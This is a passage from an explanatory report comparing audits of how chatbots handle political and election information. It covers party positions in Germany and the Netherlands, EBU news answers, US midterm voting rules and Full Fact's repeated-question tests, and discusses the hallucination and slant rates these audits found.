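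When the supplied text lacked the evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but then often answered from memory, which lowered their scores to 83% and 74%. Of the answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. The prompt told the models to say so if they couldn't find the answer in the text, but it didn't forbid answering from memory. Some voters would surely prefer a labelled answer that is right 93% of the time to no answer.

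Peters and colleagues object that parties change their positions after a model's training ends. They think the models did so well partly because the training data ran until shortly before the elections. Qwen answered from memory most often about the left-wing party Die Linke, whose score in this condition was 28 points lower than the other parties'.

The vague passages led to a less visible kind of invention. In the CDU/CSU example, the rewritten passage called peace in Europe a priority of the highest strategic importance and described support for Ukraine as a core task that needed serious thought, but it didn't state whether the party wanted to send weapons. Across the German questions, 24% of responses failed the check for invented claims, and 39% didn't tell the reader that the evidence was unclear. The judges rarely found outside knowledge in these responses, and the models had mostly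 inferred a position that the passage didn't contain.

When the evidence was contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first and ignored the conflict. Claude tended to mention both positions without covering either fully. In the Dutch test, the models didn't favour the first passage and scored somewhat higher, but the order of difficulty across conditions was the same.

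Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth* mentions a chatbot that attributed statements about Ukraine to the wrong Dutch party. The article doesn't identify the party, the chatbot or where the story came from, so it is weak evidence that this happened.

### Softened rhetoric

Models most often failed to be impartial by toning down what a party had said. Lee and colleagues trained models to remove emotional language from the news, but someone who asks what a party thinks may also want to know how strongly it feels. GPT-5.4 softened German parties' language the most. The gaps between parties were largest for Die Linke and the right-wing AfD.

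Peters and colleagues tested whether the party's name mattered by replacing it with a neutral label such as "Party A" and leaving the rest of the passage unchanged. GPT-5.4 then preserved more of the rhetoric. The AfD's score improved most, while the score of the centre-left SPD hardly changed. This suggests that the model had reacted to who was speaking as well as to the words. Answering in English also narrowed the gaps. The Dutch results were less clear. A similar change appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was only half as large.

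When the evidence was vague, replacing party names with neutral labels slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties, perhaps because the models could no longer fill the gaps with positions associated with the party. For BSW, a new German party, GPT-5.4 and Qwen did worse without the name. BSW gave reasons for only 17 of the 38 statements, so its results are less reliable.

A more basic problem with the softening scores is that the judges compared the responses with the rewritten passages, which used stronger language than the parties' own words. The Dutch Socialist Party, for example, wrote in three plain sentences that demonstrating is a basic right and that the police may not arbitrarily record who takes part. The rewritten passage called the right "inalienable" and said the party was "fiercely" opposed. A model that dropped "fiercely" could fail the check even though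 its response was closer to what the party wrote.

Intensifying words more than doubled in frequency in both countries. Peters and colleagues found almost no correlation between a passage's growth and whether the response passed the check, and the parties still differed among passages that had grown by similar amounts. So the rewriting probably doesn't explain why the AfD's language was softened more than the SPD's, but it makes the overall amount of softening hard to interpret. The judges also agreed less about softening than about the other impartiality checks, and no humans reviewed their verdicts.

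### News answers from 22 broadcasters

Outside a controlled test, a chatbot has to find its own evidence. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined how well chatbots do this with news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

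They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all answers, 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context. These figures overlap because an answer could have several problems.

The 31% sourcing figure includes claims that the cited page doesn't support, missing sources, and unverifiable source descriptions. Only the unsupported claims are hallucinations in the sense used for grounded tasks, and the figure doesn't show how many there were. The figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with at most 24% for any other chatbot. All four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

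Many of the errors were outdated facts. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that described him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

Other errors were hallucinations. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, Gemini wrote that he "is described as" Putin's "bridgehead in the EU". The source it cited didn't contain the phrase. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

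The journalists also looked for "editorialization", meaning words that weren't in the cited source and implied a point of view. This is the closest any of these audits came to rating political hallucination directly. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own journalists found less editorialization the second time. The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, while significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used different versions of the chatbots, so the comparison is rough.

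The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The chatbots are also well out of date. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

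In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had experts test five leading models, which often gave inaccurate or misleading answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the most detailed audit before the American midterms of November 2026, found more mixed results. The audit, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

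Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. The researchers wrote complete answers from official sources before judging the models. A language model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts made the final decisions. The Spanish figure for incomplete answers below is approximate because it is calculated from the other two.

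| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at the core but incomplete or unclear | 16% | 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

The headline figure for English, 29%, combines the last two rows. An incomplete answer can do harm, for instance by omitting a step required for a valid ballot, but it usually isn't a hallucination.

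About half of the errors in English were outdated answers. Arizona voters whose signatures officials couldn't verify had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, but five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language. Because models of very different quality made the same mistake, De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find.

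OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. Government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's, so a high share of official sources wasn't necessary for a good result. Citing a source did seem to matter, because only a third of the answers without any citation were complete. The audit classified the sources by type, which doesn't show whether each page supported the claim it was cited for.

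The remaining five questions for each state contained a false or misleading claim, such as one about voting by noncitizens. The models rejected the claim in 91% of the English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. They did worse on vague suspicions than on specific stories that journalists had already debunked. In North Carolina, only xAI's Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did well on 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

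De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the error rates they report are probably higher than a national test would find. They also asked each question only once, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

### From 0% to 90%

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American nonprofit States United, reports no factual errors in 402 responses collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February 2026. A few months earlier, ChatGPT had made errors in 8.2% of its answers and Google in 6.9%, though that round covered more states.

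Google improved partly because, during the study, it began replacing its election summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. This doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which also scored 0%. But when the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers. They counted these answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate, although a voter who thought the list was complete would be misled. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

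At the other extreme, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all answers must have failed only on bias or sources. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right.

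| Audit | Headline | Wrong or outdated facts | Support and sourcing | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 45% had a significant problem | 20% | 31%, including both unsupported claims and missing sources | Rated separately, as editorialization |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | 29% not both accurate and complete | 12% | Types of source only | Not rated |
| States United, second round | 0% had a factual error | 0% | 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the official site | Not rated |
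| Forum AI | 90% failed | 36% | Part of the 90% | Part of the 90% |

None of these headline figures is a hallucination rate, because none separates unsupported claims from supported ones. The third column can include errors copied from outdated pages and leaves out unsupported claims that happened to be true.

### The same question on different days

Asking a chatbot each question only once can't show whether its answers change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

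Full Fact separately scores factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. This is more useful than a single failure rate. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

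In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to fact-check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Most of the errors involved fake or mislabelled pictures and videos, but a few resembled the invented tweets in *NeuS*. For example, Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the United Kingdom had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

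A Gemini model made a different kind of error when it claimed that King Charles had expressed concerns about the policies of London's mayor. It linked to articles as evidence, but they were fake news.

Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through a similar channel, so the same objection applies to much of their audit.

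Answers can also depend on who is asking. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes research on this by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues used no chat history or saved profile, so their results may not hold for a voter who has discussed politics with the same chatbot for months.
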